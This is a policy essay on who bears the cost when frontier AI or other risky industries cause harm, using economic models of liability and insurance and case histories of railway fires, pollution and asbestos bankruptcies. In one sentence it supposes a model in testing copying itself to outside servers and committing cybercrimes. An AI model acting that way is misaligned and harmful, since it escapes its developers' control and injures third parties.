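# Who Pays When AI Causes Harm: Lessons From Past Technologies on Liability, Insurance and Public Cost

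## How private risks become public costs

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm done to someone else. When an industrial accident hurts people, the firm that caused it is supposed to pay, from its own funds or through its insurer. Often it pays only part of the cost or none of it, and the rest falls on the injured people, their own insurers or taxpayers. Legislators and judges have faced this problem in oil, asbestos, nuclear power and most other industries that can cause large-scale damage. It now arises with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models.

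Economists use the term "externality" for a cost of an activity that falls on people who neither run it nor buy from it. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, gives the textbook case of a home near a factory smokestack. The factory's owner pays for fuel and wages but not for the neighbours' health care. The owner's costs are therefore lower than the costs to society, and the factory produces more than it would if the owner had to cover them all.

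Steam railways were an earlier case. Locomotives threw out sparks and red-hot coals that set fire to crops, woods and buildings beside the line. Wilde (2019) recounts in *Railway Sparks* that Marshall Fowler complained to the Stockton and Darlington Railway in 1832 about fire damage to his plantation, and that British engineers had still not solved the problem when main-line steam ended in 1968. The economist Arthur Pigou used the sparks to illustrate costs "thrown upon people not directly concerned".

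Pigou's usual remedy for an externality was a tax equal to the harm. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase took up the same example and argued that making the railway pay for all the damage can also be wasteful, because a farmer who receives full market price for burnt crops has no reason to keep them away from the track. Coase also thought that the two sides could sometimes strike a bargain without government involvement. Helbling notes that such a bargain needs clear property rights, low negotiating costs and good information on both sides. A railway might manage that with one large landlord, but probably not with every farmer along the line.

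### Customers and third parties

Whether the injured person was the firm's customer matters a great deal. A third party is someone harmed by a product or activity who is neither its maker nor its customer. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) contrasts a customer whose water heater bursts with third parties who live beside a road where a petrol tanker explodes.

He shows why the difference matters with the example of a product that costs 10 to make. A firm can spend 2 more per unit on care, meaning anything that makes harm less likely or less severe. This cuts the expected accident loss per unit (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) from 9 to 3. If the losses fall on customers who know the risks, the careless firm goes out of business even without court action. Its product sells for 10 but costs the buyer 19 once the expected loss is included, while the careful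 firm's sells for 12 and costs 15.

If the same losses instead fall on strangers who have no legal claim, the buyer compares 10 with 12 and picks the cheaper product. People by the roadside bear the expected loss of 9, though they had no part in the sale and could not influence it by refusing to buy.

Real customers are less well protected than the ones in this example. Shavell accepts that most people know little about the risks of cars, drugs or machines, and a buyer who cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one gives neither a reason to spend the extra 2. Customers therefore need liability law too, although better information would help them somewhat and would help third parties much less.

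The same distinction applies to harm from AI. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, contrasts an AI coding agent that introduces a bug into a client's core platform with a model still in testing that copies itself to outside servers and commits serious cybercrimes. The client chose its supplier and could have negotiated over who would pay for a failure, but the victims of the cybercrimes could not. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI*, a set of comments on a state policy paper, draw the same distinction. They would let developers, users and intermediaries divide liability among themselves by contract, except for harm to third parties, who have no contract with any of them.

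### The rules that decide who pays

Injurers are ordinarily liable only if they were negligent, meaning they failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. American and English courts limit strict liability to a short list of activities that remain dangerous even when done with care, such as blasting or transporting nuclear materials.

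Even a negligence rule that works perfectly leaves some losses with third parties. In Shavell's example, the firm spends 2 on care under either negligence or strict liability, because otherwise it would have to pay for losses of 9. Losses of 3 remain despite this care. Under negligence, a careful firm doesn't have to pay for them, so the product sells for 12 and third parties bear those losses. Under strict liability, the firm pays for them and the price rises to 15. A customer who values the product at 13 would buy it under negligence but not under strict liability, and not buying is the better outcome because the product costs society 15.

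Limited liability also protects a firm's owners. Shareholders can lose the money they put into a company, but its creditors cannot pursue them for more. Moss (2008), in *Risk, Responsibility, and the Role of Government*, describes this as a shift of risk from shareholders to creditors, and reports that New York wrote it into a general law for manufacturing companies in 1811. A bank can charge a higher interest rate for taking on that risk, but someone whose house burns down after a tanker crash becomes a creditor without having agreed to any terms. Because of this difference, Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, would keep limited liability for debts to lenders and other contractual creditors but end it for claims by accident victims. They argue that in accident cases it leads firms to spend too little on care and draws too much investment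 into hazardous industries.

Liability insurance pays the damages a firm owes, up to a limit, in return for a premium, and so spreads the loss across everyone who buys cover. It also creates moral hazard, because a firm has less incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. The problem is smaller if the insurer can observe how careful a firm is and set the premium accordingly, since the firm then saves money by being careful, much as it would if it were uninsured. If the insurer cannot observe care, full cover would invite carelessness. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that firms then typically buy only partial cover, which leaves them with some of the risk.

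### Four ways a loss leaves the firm

The simplest way a private risk becomes a public cost is that the firm runs out of money. A company with assets of $10 million that causes harm of $100 million will pay $10 million at most, and less if it has borrowed against those assets, because secured lenders come ahead of accident victims in bankruptcy. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when its assets are too small to pay the full damages a court could award. A large company is judgment-proof only against a very large accident, but it can put its dangerous work into a small subsidiary. *Against Limited Liability* (LoPucki 2026) describes how this works in the United States. The parent company collects the subsidiary's profits as dividends while nothing goes wrong, and abandons it if something does. No generally applicable American law requires a business to hold a minimum amount of capital or to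 buy liability insurance. The unpaid part falls on the victims, their health or property insurers (and therefore those insurers' other policyholders), and any public body that has to treat the injured or clean up the site.

Victims can also go uncompensated because the harm surfaces too late or leaves too little evidence of who caused it. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that state laws commonly keep shareholders liable for a dissolved company's debts for three to five years, but some products and manufacturing processes create hazards that stay hidden for much longer. Arthur Jeffreys, the Member of Parliament who promoted a bill for the farmers beside the railways, told the House of Commons in 1901 that it was very hard to identify the engine that had started a fire, and successful claims usually rested on a witness who had seen the sparks fly.

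In economic theory, courts can correct for harms that escape liability by raising damages when an injurer is held liable. If an injurer is held liable for only one harm in four, damages of four times the harm make its expected payment equal the harm it causes. Shavell gives the general formula as h/q, where h is the harm and q is the probability of being held liable. But this works only if the defendant still exists and can afford the higher damages. Otherwise, the victims and their insurers pay, or sometimes another firm does. Many American state courts have held a company that buys a business and continues its product line responsible for the seller's past harms.

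Legislatures and courts can also limit or bar claims, and the railways benefited from both. English judges reasoned that because Parliament had authorised the companies to run steam trains, a company was liable for fires only if it had been negligent. Farmers' representatives spent five years seeking a strict liability law. The Railway Fires Act of 1905 gave them one, but a committee had added a liability cap (a legal maximum on what an injurer must pay for one event) of £100. The Act covered crops but not buildings, and a farmer had seven days to give notice of a claim. Parliament raised the cap to £200 in 1923 and did not change it again until 1981.

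Above the cap, crop owners bore the loss unless they could prove negligence. Most who tried failed on the technical evidence, though one plaintiff succeeded in 1945 after sparks from a branch-line train in Norfolk did £4,630 of damage. Insurance was a poor substitute because, supporters of the 1905 Act told Parliament, most insurers excluded crops near the line or charged extortionate premiums. Wilde found no evidence that the capped scheme gave the railway companies any further incentive to solve the spark problem.

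Finally, the government may pay. It can promise this in advance, through a guarantee or a public insurance fund, or decide after a disaster that it has no acceptable alternative. Taxpayers then bear the loss, unless the state recovers the money through a levy on other firms in the industry, which those firms and their customers pay. An unwritten promise can affect behaviour as much as a written one. Trout calls the weaker incentive of a firm that expects a bailout "charity hazard".

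These routes often combine. For example, a firm fails, its victims go unpaid, and a government that never meant to insure anybody sets up a compensation fund. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) gives four considerations for deciding whether a society should control a risk through lawsuits or direct regulation: whether the injurer may be unable to pay, whether it may escape suit, whether the authorities or the firm know more about the risk, and what each system costs to run. He argues that activities that threaten health or the environment often need regulation because lawsuits control them poorly.

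### When the public cost is deliberate

A government may have good reason to share a risk. Private insurers sometimes know too little about a danger to price it, and any private insurer can fail. Moss also observes that critics have warned of moral hazard with every major policy of this kind in American history, including limited liability in Massachusetts in 1830 and federal deposit insurance in 1933. Both policies survived, and the bank runs that had been common before 1933 largely disappeared.

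This is a fair warning against treating moral hazard as a decisive objection, but it is weaker as a defence of making strangers pay. Depositors gain from deposit insurance, and lenders can charge more to cover the risk of limited liability, but a bystander gets neither benefit. Moss cites scholars who doubt that heavy industry could have grown as fast without the capital that limited liability attracted. LoPucki replies that, for accidents, limited liability attracts capital only to the extent that firms escape paying for the harm they do. Neither settles how large the gain was or whether it outweighed the harm.

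It can be hard to tell whether anyone chose to make the public bear a cost. Coase treated the railways' immunity as the result of government action. The legal historian Brian Simpson objected that judges had created the defence and that Parliament had probably never intended anything so generous. Wilde's reading of the debates favours Coase on the later period, because railway interests in Parliament knew what the existing law was worth to them and worked to keep it. Sir Frederick Banbury, who chaired the Great Northern Railway, was among the fiercest opponents of the farmers' bill and played a large part in the committee that weakened it. Parliament did make a choice in 1905, but the companies that gained from it helped draft the law.

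### The question for advanced AI

For frontier developers, the question is which of the four routes are open and whether two proposed measures, compulsory insurance and a liability cap, would close or widen them. Compulsory insurance is a legal duty to hold a set amount of liability cover before operating.

Compulsory insurance can cover damages that a firm might otherwise be unable to pay, though it may also bring moral hazard. It does little where the law gives victims no claim. Weil and Arnold, who favour liability as a tool for governing AI, argue that if developers do not expect to be liable, requiring them to insure will not solve the problem, because the policies would no longer reflect the risk. They expect that investigators will generally be able to trace harm to a particular AI system, but this would be harder if an attacker used a stolen or freely copied model.

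A liability cap deliberately leaves all losses above it with victims or the state, so it has to be justified by what the public gets in exchange. How much a cap matters depends first on how much a developer could pay without one. LoPucki lists AI among technologies whose operators will have limited liability and almost no assets not already pledged to creditors. That description fits a thinly funded subsidiary better than a large company that holds its models and money in the same legal entity.

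## Firms that cannot pay for the harm they might cause

A judgment-proof firm leaves its victims partly unpaid, and it also has less reason to prevent accidents because it has less to lose. Shavell (1986) set out the standard model of this weaker incentive in *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

The model describes a firm with assets A that may cause an accident with harm H. The firm spends x on care, and p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. Under strict liability the firm owes H after an accident but can hand over no more than A. If it looks only at its average costs, it chooses x to minimise

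x + p(x) × min(A, H)

where min(A, H) is the smaller of the two amounts. The cost to society is x + p(x) × H. When A is at least as large as H, the two expressions are the same, and the firm chooses the level of care that is best for society. When A is smaller, the firm spends too little. Shavell's illustration is an injurer with $30,000, who has no more reason to avoid a $100,000 accident than a $30,000 one.

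### A $100 billion accident

Suppose a firm's activity has a 2% chance of causing an accident that does $100 billion of harm. A $500 million safety measure would cut that chance to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion, so society would gain twice what the measure costs.

A firm with only $20 billion to lose would decline the measure. Its expected loss would fall from $400 million (2% of $20 billion) to $200 million (1%), a saving of $200 million for a measure that costs $500 million. The firm would accept only if it had at least $50 billion to lose, because 1% of $50 billion is $500 million.

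The threshold is as low as $50 billion only because the measure costs much less than the harm it prevents. If it cost $900 million, society would still gain from it, but a firm would need $90 billion at stake to justify paying for it. A $20 billion firm would refuse to pay anything at all for some useful measures. Suppose a measure left the chance of an accident at 2% but limited the damage to $60 billion. Society would save $800 million in expected harm, but the firm would save nothing, because an accident of either size would take everything it had.

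The liability rule also affects whether a firm takes precautions. Suppose that courts apply a negligence rule and count the original measure as part of reasonable care. A firm that adopts it then owes nothing even if the accident happens, so spending the $500 million removes its whole expected loss instead of half. A firm with $25 billion would now adopt the measure, since 2% of $25 billion is $500 million. Shavell proved more generally that negligence leads firms to take proper care at lower asset levels than strict liability does. This assumes that courts know what proper care was, which may be difficult with a new technology. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that the two rules also differ in how likely the injurer is to pay.

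Low assets also lead firms to take on projects that are expected to do more harm than good. Without the measure, the $20 billion firm has an expected loss of $400 million, so it will go ahead with any project that earns more than that. But the expected harm to society is $2 billion. If the project earns $1 billion, the firm will proceed, and society will be worse off by an expected $1 billion.

A safety regulator would only partly solve this problem. If the regulator forced the firm to adopt the measure, the firm's costs would rise to $700 million. A project that earned $1 billion would still look profitable to the firm, even though it would cost society $1.5 billion, counting the measure and the remaining risk. Shavell makes the general point that a firm that complies with regulations does not have to pay for the expected harm that remains.

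### Adding insurance

Now suppose the law requires the firm to buy insurance for the full $100 billion, and insurers charge a premium equal to the claims they expect to pay. An insurer that can check whether the firm has adopted the measure will charge $2 billion without it and $1 billion with it. The measure costs $500 million and saves the firm $1 billion in premiums, so the firm adopts it.

If the insurer cannot check whether the firm has taken the measure, the premium cannot depend on it. Taking the measure would cost the firm $500 million and would not lower its premium. The insurer therefore expects the firm not to take it and charges $2 billion.

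| Situation | Firm's cost without the measure | Firm's cost with the measure | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No insurance, $20 billion at stake | $400 million | $700 million | Declines |
| No insurance, $50 billion at stake | $1 billion | $1 billion | Indifferent |
| No insurance, $100 billion or more at stake | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | Accepts |
| Full insurance, insurer prices the measure | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | Accepts |
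| Full insurance, insurer cannot see the measure | $2 billion | $2.5 billion | Declines |

If an insurer can check whether a firm has taken the measure and set the premium accordingly, a firm with $20 billion faces the same costs as one that could pay for the whole accident. Otherwise, insurance may lead firms to take fewer precautions. Without insurance, the firm with $20 billion would still decline this $500 million measure, but it would pay for a similar one costing $100 million. Full insurance removes its reason to do so. A firm with $60 billion would adopt the $500 million measure if uninsured, but not if fully insured.

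Even then, the premium helps by making the firm pay for the expected harm before it starts. The project that earned $1 billion is no longer worth starting if the premium is $2 billion. In Shavell's analysis, if firms are strictly liable and must insure in full, they make the right decision about whether to engage in an activity, given the level of care they will take. This holds even if insurers cannot observe that care.

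The firm would not buy this insurance voluntarily. It would have to pay $2 billion to avoid an expected loss of $400 million, because four-fifths of the $100 billion policy would cover losses that a $20 billion firm could never have paid. Shavell found that injurers who are indifferent to risk never buy cover for harm greater than their assets. Those who dislike risk buy it only if their assets are above a certain level, and that level is higher when insurers cannot observe how careful the injurer is.

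### When care uses up the firm's own money

Shavell's 1986 model treats care as effort, like a driver's attention, which doesn't reduce the injurer's wealth, but most industrial safety measures cost money. In *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, Beard (1990) showed that Shavell's result can reverse when care costs money. A firm that might go bankrupt may take too much care or too little, and a richer firm does not always take more care than a poorer one.

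Money that a firm spends on safety before an accident is no longer there for victims to claim afterwards. In *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, Miceli and Segerson (2002) use a simple model in which the firm minimises x + p(x)(A − x), where x is its spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident and A is its initial assets. Each dollar spent on care leaves the firm with one dollar less to lose in an accident, so it costs the firm only 1 − p(x) dollars on average.

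The discount is large if accidents are likely. For example, a firm with $95 million might have a 50% chance of doing $100 million of harm, which a $6 million safety measure would cut to 45%. The measure is not worthwhile for society, since it prevents only $5 million in expected harm. Without the measure, the firm expects to lose $47.5 million. With it, the firm spends $6 million and has a 45% chance of losing its remaining $89 million, for an expected total of about $46 million, so it takes the measure. A firm with $200 million could pay for the harm in full, so it would decline.

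The discount matters much less for rare disasters. In the $100 billion example, the chance of an accident with the measure in place is 1%, so the discount on $500 million is $5 million. This lowers the asset threshold from $50 billion to $49.5 billion. Trout, citing work by Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci and Gerrit De Geest, adds that the discount applies to care that makes an accident less likely, but not to care that makes it smaller.

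Miceli and Segerson show that, because suing costs money, a firm with modest assets may spend heavily on care so that too little is left to make a lawsuit worthwhile. A somewhat richer firm finds this too expensive, so it accepts that victims may sue and spends less on care.

### Future profits and reputation

When a firm goes bankrupt, its owners lose its future profits as well as its current assets. Trout discusses a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which this loss gives firms a motive to survive. If the $20 billion firm also expects future profits worth $30 billion today, it has $50 billion at stake, enough for the measure to break even.

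Those profits can give a firm good reason to be careful, but the firm may still be unable to pay victims. If it shuts down after the accident, most of the $30 billion may disappear before anyone can claim it.

The motive to survive can also work against safety. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, a firm whose survival is threatened mainly by poor trading needs its cash for other things, so it takes less care than its low assets alone would imply. If the main threat is an accident, the firm may take more care than is efficient. Trout cites studies that found less safe products or more workplace injuries at firms with low operating margins, though he notes that several other effects of tight budgets could explain these findings.

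A firm also has more to lose from an accident if customers leave afterwards. According to Trout's survey of the theory, concern for reputation often brings firms closer to the right level of care, but its effect weakens as competition increases. The models behind this finding deal with harm to customers, who may keep buying if the harm falls on strangers instead.

### Minimum assets or compulsory insurance

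Governments commonly address this problem by forbidding firms to operate without a minimum level of assets or by requiring liability insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two approaches in a model where the government can observe injurers' assets but not how careful they are. Under the insurance rule in the model, injurers can count their own assets toward the required amount and buy cover for the rest. Shavell found this rule in most of the statutes he examined.

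A minimum asset rule excludes the parties with the least to lose, who would take the least care, but some of those parties ought to operate. In the $100 billion example, a minimum of $50 billion would ensure that every remaining firm had reason to adopt the measure. It would also close a firm with $20 billion in assets whose project, worth $3 billion, would benefit society even without the measure. Shavell proves that the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm. A firm that can pay for nearly all the harm has nearly the right incentives, so society loses more than it gains by excluding it.

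If insurers can observe how much care policyholders take, Shavell proves that the best insurance requirement always beats the best asset requirement. The $20 billion firm can stay in business, buy cover for the shortfall and adopt the measure to lower its premium. Requiring cover for the full harm may still be too strict, because it can exclude people who cannot afford the premium, such as a driver who would greatly enjoy having a car but has little money. Firms that can borrow against their expected earnings don't have this problem, and Shavell concludes that they should have to carry full cover when they endanger third parties. When firms endanger only their own customers, he finds that both kinds of requirement tend to do more harm than good, because buyers already take the risk into account.

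If insurers cannot observe care, either compulsory insurance or a minimum asset rule may be better. Insurance is better where precautions make little difference and the main problem is that too many people engage in the activity. In one of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, however careful people are. People who gain 15 from it should take part, and people who gain 5 should not. A minimum asset rule has to require assets of 50 to deter those who gain 5, but it then also excludes people who would gain 15 and have less than 50. Compulsory insurance costs each person 10, which deters those who gain 5 but lets those who gain 15 take part if they can pay the premium.

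Minimum asset rules can work better than insurance rules when care matters and the cost of insurance weakens the incentive to take it. In Shavell's example, care costs 2.49 and cuts the chance of doing harm of 100 from 15% to 10%. Uninsured people with assets of 50 take care because it lowers their expected loss by 2.50. People with assets of 20 do not. A minimum asset rule of 50 excludes the people with 20, so only the careful group remains. An insurance rule either admits the people with 20, who remain careless, or requires so much cover that the premium reduces the other group's assets until care is no longer worth its cost to them. Because care saves the people with 50 only 0.01 more than it costs, the example shows that asset rules can be better, but not how often they are.

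The harm an uninformed insurer does depends on how the duty to insure is written. If the rule counts the firm's own assets toward the required $100 billion, the $20 billion firm would need about $82 billion of cover, at a premium of about $1.6 billion. An accident would still wipe out the roughly $18 billion it had left, so the safety measure would save it $184 million, compared with $200 million if it were uninsured. A policy that paid the entire $100 billion would eliminate this saving. A government that doubts insurers' ability to monitor a technology therefore has good reason to keep the firm's own money at risk.

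The ranking also depends on the kind of care at issue. Trout compares Shavell's paper with later work by Chulyoung Kim and Paul Koh, and suggests that asset requirements may be better where injurers mainly control the probability of an accident, and insurance where they mainly control its size. Evans and Gilpatric favour asset requirements for firms in financial distress, even if insurers have perfect information. Trout disagrees, arguing that a minimum asset requirement pushes struggling firms closer to closure, and that insurers can enforce safety codes, fund research or refuse cover as well as set premiums. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in the answer, but his objection to asset requirements is sound, if limited, since a minimum does not give a struggling firm any money.

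Both remedies also help victims collect damages, which Shavell thinks is probably the main reason governments adopt them. He considers this the weaker justification because lawsuits are an expensive way to deliver compensation. He cites a survey which found that American victims received only 42% of what defendants paid.

The alternatives he discusses include banning liability insurance, as the Soviet Union once did, and extending liability to someone with more money, such as a parent company or a lender. Extending liability puts more assets at stake and can increase care if the parent or lender can monitor the injurer. American courts extended liability to polluters' parent companies until the Supreme Court restricted the practice in 1998. Researchers could then measure what happened when companies had less to lose.

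### Parent companies after *Bestfoods*

The Superfund law of 1980 makes the owners and operators of contaminated sites in the United States pay for cleaning them up. If a subsidiary could not pay, its parent company's liability at first depended on where the plant was. Some regional appeals courts held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Others held it liable only under ordinary company law, which lets courts disregard limited liability in cases of abuse such as fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*, ruling that a parent is liable only under ordinary company law or if it ran the polluting facility itself.

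The ruling gave parents new protection in some regions and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to study how companies respond when their parents have less at stake. They used plants' reports to the federal Toxics Release Inventory from 1994 to 2003, which covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. About half of the observations came from regions where the ruling increased protection. They compared changes at plants in those regions with changes at other plants that had the same parent or released the same chemicals. They focused on ground pollution, the main target of Superfund clean-ups.

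Ground emissions rose 5% to 9% at the affected plants, relative to the others, over the five years after the ruling. Akey and Appel found no such increase at plants without a parent company. This counts against explanations such as a regional boom or a change in local attitudes to pollution, which should have raised emissions at those plants too. The result also held when they left out each of the eleven court regions in turn.

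The increase came mainly from subsidiaries with weak credit scores and from parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. Shavell's model would predict the pattern among subsidiaries, since a parent's protection matters only if the subsidiary cannot pay. Among listed companies, the increase came mainly from those whose executives' pay was more sensitive to swings in the share price. Akey and Appel advise caution about these comparisons, because the affected and unaffected plants within each group differed in other ways.

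Less care seems to explain the rise better than more production. Plants became 15% to 17% less likely, and by some estimates up to 35% less likely, to report changes to their production processes that reduced waste, such as modified equipment. Simple operating practices, such as better record keeping, did not change. Neither output nor employment rose measurably. The study therefore supports the model's prediction that firms will take less care, but not its prediction that they will also do more of a risky activity. Akey and Appel suggest that production did not rise because the costs of preventing and cleaning up ground pollution are mostly fixed, and so have little effect on how much a plant produces.

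The 5% to 9% figure is less precise than it looks. More than four in five of the records show no ground emissions, so Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms. They then expressed the estimated change as a share of the average logarithm, which is not the same as a percentage change in pounds released. *Count (and count-like) data in finance* (Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw, 2022) showed that regressions of this type produce estimates that have no natural interpretation and can have the wrong sign.

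Two results besides those regressions support the direction of the effect. Ground emissions rose as a share of plants' total emissions, and plants with listed parents became about 3 percentage points more likely to release a given chemical into the ground at all. The fall in waste-reducing changes also holds without the logarithm.

Plants reported their own emissions, but a government audit found that the figures for most industries were within 3% of the auditors' estimates. Akey and Appel did not weigh the cost of the extra pollution against any benefit of protecting parent companies from liability. A study of routine pollution also cannot show how large the effect would be for a disaster with a 1% or 2% chance of happening, where a firm has no yearly record of releases to manage.

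The study also bears on the basic model's assumption that the firm's assets are fixed. After the ruling, the affected subsidiaries became about 1 percentage point more likely to have a high-risk credit score, from an average of 4.3%. Greater exposure to clean-up costs may explain some of this. Akey and Appel also suggest that parent companies had more reason to leave their subsidiaries short of money, since the parents would no longer have to cover clean-up costs the subsidiaries couldn't pay.

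## Harm that appears decades later: asbestos, toxic waste and abandoned wells

The plants that Akey and Appel studied reported their pollution every year, so regulators could see it soon after it happened. Other hazards stay hidden for decades. In that time, a company can spend the money that victims will later need or pay it out to shareholders, and it may dissolve or go bankrupt before anyone falls ill. It may also sell its ageing sites to a buyer that cannot afford to clean them up. By the time people are sick, witnesses have died and employers have thrown away their records, so some victims cannot prove who harmed them.

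Delay can make harm easier to pay for if the company sets money aside early. Suppose a factory's work will cause $300 million of harm in 30 years. If the owner put about $69 million into a fund at the start and earned 5% a year, the fund would cover the bill. But if nobody requires the company to set up a fund, it can pay out the $69 million as dividends.

The sociologists Craig Calhoun and Henryk Hiller call harms of this kind "insidious injuries". They point out that, besides being delayed, the illness affects only some of the people exposed and may have other causes, and that the victims are scattered. Calhoun and Hiller also argue that a large company can postpone its liability and sometimes escape it, yet may be the only party with enough money to compensate people decades later.

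### Asbestos

Asbestos is a heat-resistant mineral that manufacturers put into insulation, roofing and pipes. Its fibres cause mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears 20 to 50 years after a person breathes them in. In *Michael Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC* (2026), Judge Niemeyer describes a man who spent about a decade sharpening saw blades from a plant that made asbestos-cement pipe. Doctors diagnosed his mesothelioma in 2023. He worked for a saw-sharpening firm and was neither an employee nor a customer of CertainTeed, which made the pipe.

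Johns-Manville was once the world's largest asbestos company. According to the law firm Motley Rice's *Johns Manville & Asbestos*, its workers were filing disability claims for lung disease as early as 1929. The company was still solvent when it filed for bankruptcy in 1982, but it faced thousands of lawsuits and could not tell how many more people would fall ill. Most of the people who would later have claims against it did not yet know this. It filed under Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law, which lets a company keep trading while it works out a settlement with its creditors.

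The settlement created a trust in 1988 to pay all present and future victims, who could no longer sue the company. The trust received more than $900 million in insurance settlements and cash, bonds worth $1.8 billion, and shares that would amount to 80% of the company's stock. From 1992 it was also entitled to a fifth of the company's profits. The old shareholders therefore gave up most of the business, whereas in many bankruptcies the company has little left to hand over.

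The trust still had far too little money. At first it paid each claim in full. Lederer (2005), the trust's finance chief, told the Senate that an unexpected surge in claims forced it to cut payments to 10% of a claim's value in 1990, less than two years after it began. Another surge in 2001 forced a cut to 5%. A victim with a $100,000 claim could therefore receive $100,000, $10,000 or $5,000, depending on when the trust paid.

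Trusts now pay a low percentage of each claim's value from the start so that early claimants don't use up the money. The Celotex Asbestos Trust, which handles claims over another bankrupt manufacturer's products, has paid 7% since June 2023. Motley Rice reports that the Manville trust has paid over $5 billion to more than a million people, and that it settled 13,572 claims in 2024 for about $49.5 million, or roughly $3,600 each. Many victims can receive more than this in total, because they breathed fibres from several companies' products and can claim from each company or its trust. Patients, their families and health insurers, including the public Medicare programme, bear any costs that the payments don't cover.

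*Company Name and Year of Bankruptcy Filing*, a list by the law firm Crowell & Moring, has 142 entries for asbestos-related bankruptcies between 1982 and May 2024, 25 of them in 2001 and 2002. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in 2011 that companies had set up 60 trusts with about $37 billion in total assets. *Uniroyal & Vi-Jon File Chapter 11 Over Asbestos and Talc Claims* (2026) describes a more recent bankruptcy, that of Uniroyal Holding, which had about 2,800 claims pending in 1986 and has faced 516,656 in all. It paid just under $500 million to settle 216,994 claims, an average of about $2,300 each. Courts dismissed another 264,232.

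One company's bankruptcy can help cause another's. CertainTeed was a minor defendant in asbestos lawsuits in the 1990s, when it paid less than $10 million a year. After the main manufacturers went bankrupt in the early 2000s, lawyers brought more claims against companies that could still pay, and CertainTeed's payments rose to an average of $80 million a year, plus $20 million to $30 million a year for lawyers. By 2019 asbestos had cost it about $2 billion, of which insurance covered only a quarter.

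### Moving the debts into a new company

In 2019 CertainTeed decided to put its asbestos debts, but not its business, through bankruptcy. A Texas law allows a company to divide itself in two and choose which debts each new company takes. The new CertainTeed kept nearly all the business. A second company, DBMP, took all the asbestos debts, $25 million in cash and a subsidiary worth about $150 million. DBMP filed for bankruptcy in January 2020, which halted the lawsuits against it, and the court also barred victims from suing the new CertainTeed. Lawyers call this manoeuvre the "Texas two-step".

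CertainTeed agreed to fund whatever DBMP owed to asbestos victims, with no upper limit. Judge Niemeyer, writing for a 2–1 majority of a federal appeals court, therefore concluded that none of the old company's assets were shielded from the claims. In his view, CertainTeed had separated the debts so that it could use a special procedure for asbestos trusts that Congress had created in 1994.

The Asbestos Creditors' Committees in the DBMP and Aldrich Bankruptcies (2026), which represent victims, gave the Supreme Court a different account. They said that five profitable companies had used the manoeuvre since 2017, and that the half kept out of bankruptcy typically receives at least 97% of the assets. By their account, that half then pays its other creditors in full and sends cash to its shareholders without the bankruptcy court's supervision, while the victims wait and some of them die.

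If the funding agreement is honored, the main loss to victims so far is time. At CertainTeed's earlier rate of $80 million a year, the bankruptcy has postponed about $550 million of payments. DBMP has promised that a pending claim will not lose value if the claimant dies, but that is little help to someone who needs money for treatment. The agreement's value also depends on the new CertainTeed's finances when payment is due, and the company can keep paying dividends until then.

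American courts disagree about whether a company that can pay its debts should be allowed to use bankruptcy. Johnson & Johnson tried the two-step for claims that its talc products caused cancer, and a federal appeals court threw out the first case because the new subsidiary was not in financial distress. In March 2025 a Houston judge rejected a $10 billion settlement proposed through another subsidiary, which was the third time the strategy had failed (Reuters, *US judge rejects J&J's $10 billion baby powder settlement*). Johnson & Johnson (2025), which calls the claims meritless, said it would fight them in the ordinary courts and reverse about $7 billion of its reserves.

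The court that covers North Carolina has been more welcoming, and all five companies filed there. The oldest case is Bestwall, named for a company that the building-products company Georgia-Pacific created in 2017. In June the Supreme Court declined to review the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Passes on Georgia-Pacific Unit 'Two-Step' Bankruptcy* (2026). In August a bankruptcy judge refused to appoint an independent trustee, who victims had hoped would speed up a settlement (Weston, *North Carolina corporate legal battle takes significant turn for families*, 2026).

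The question is still not settled. Law360's *4th Circ. 'Haven' Sets Up High Court Test On Texas Two-Step* reported in November 2026 that opponents had again asked the Supreme Court to rule. ABI's *Funding Agreement in a Texas Two-Step Can Be Value* adds that the judge in the DBMP case wants a trial on whether the split was a fraudulent transfer, which illegally puts assets out of creditors' reach.

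### Moving the dangerous work out first

A company can also protect itself from liability before anyone is hurt, by leaving its most dangerous tasks to small firms with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that slow-developing diseases encourage this more than other hazards do, because the damages are large and a small firm has many years to close before the first worker falls ill.

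Ringleb and Wiggins tested the idea with a regression analysis of small firms entering the American economy between 1967 and 1980. They linked a higher rate of entry by small corporations in hazardous industries to changes in liability law in the early 1970s, which made it easier for injured people to win damages. Economists usually quote the estimate as an increase of about 20% in the number of small corporations over the period, due to the wish to avoid liability.

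That is a large effect, but we can't tell from a count of new firms why they appeared. *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* (Hamilton 1998) showed that higher liability can bring in new firms even when every firm can pay in full. In its model, the damage from an accident may rise faster than a firm's output. When firms must pay for more of that damage, smaller operations become cheaper per unit, so each existing firm shrinks and leaves room for others.

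A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be in Hamilton's model. Suppose 80 firms each make 10 units, and an accident at any of them costs 100 plus the square of its output, or 200. If liability rises so that an accident costs 100 plus four times the square of output, each firm cuts its output to 5 units. The price rises from 20 to about 28 and customers buy less, but the number of firms still grows to about 143, even though none of them is evading liability. Each firm also takes more care, which lowers its chance of an accident from 50% to 35%.

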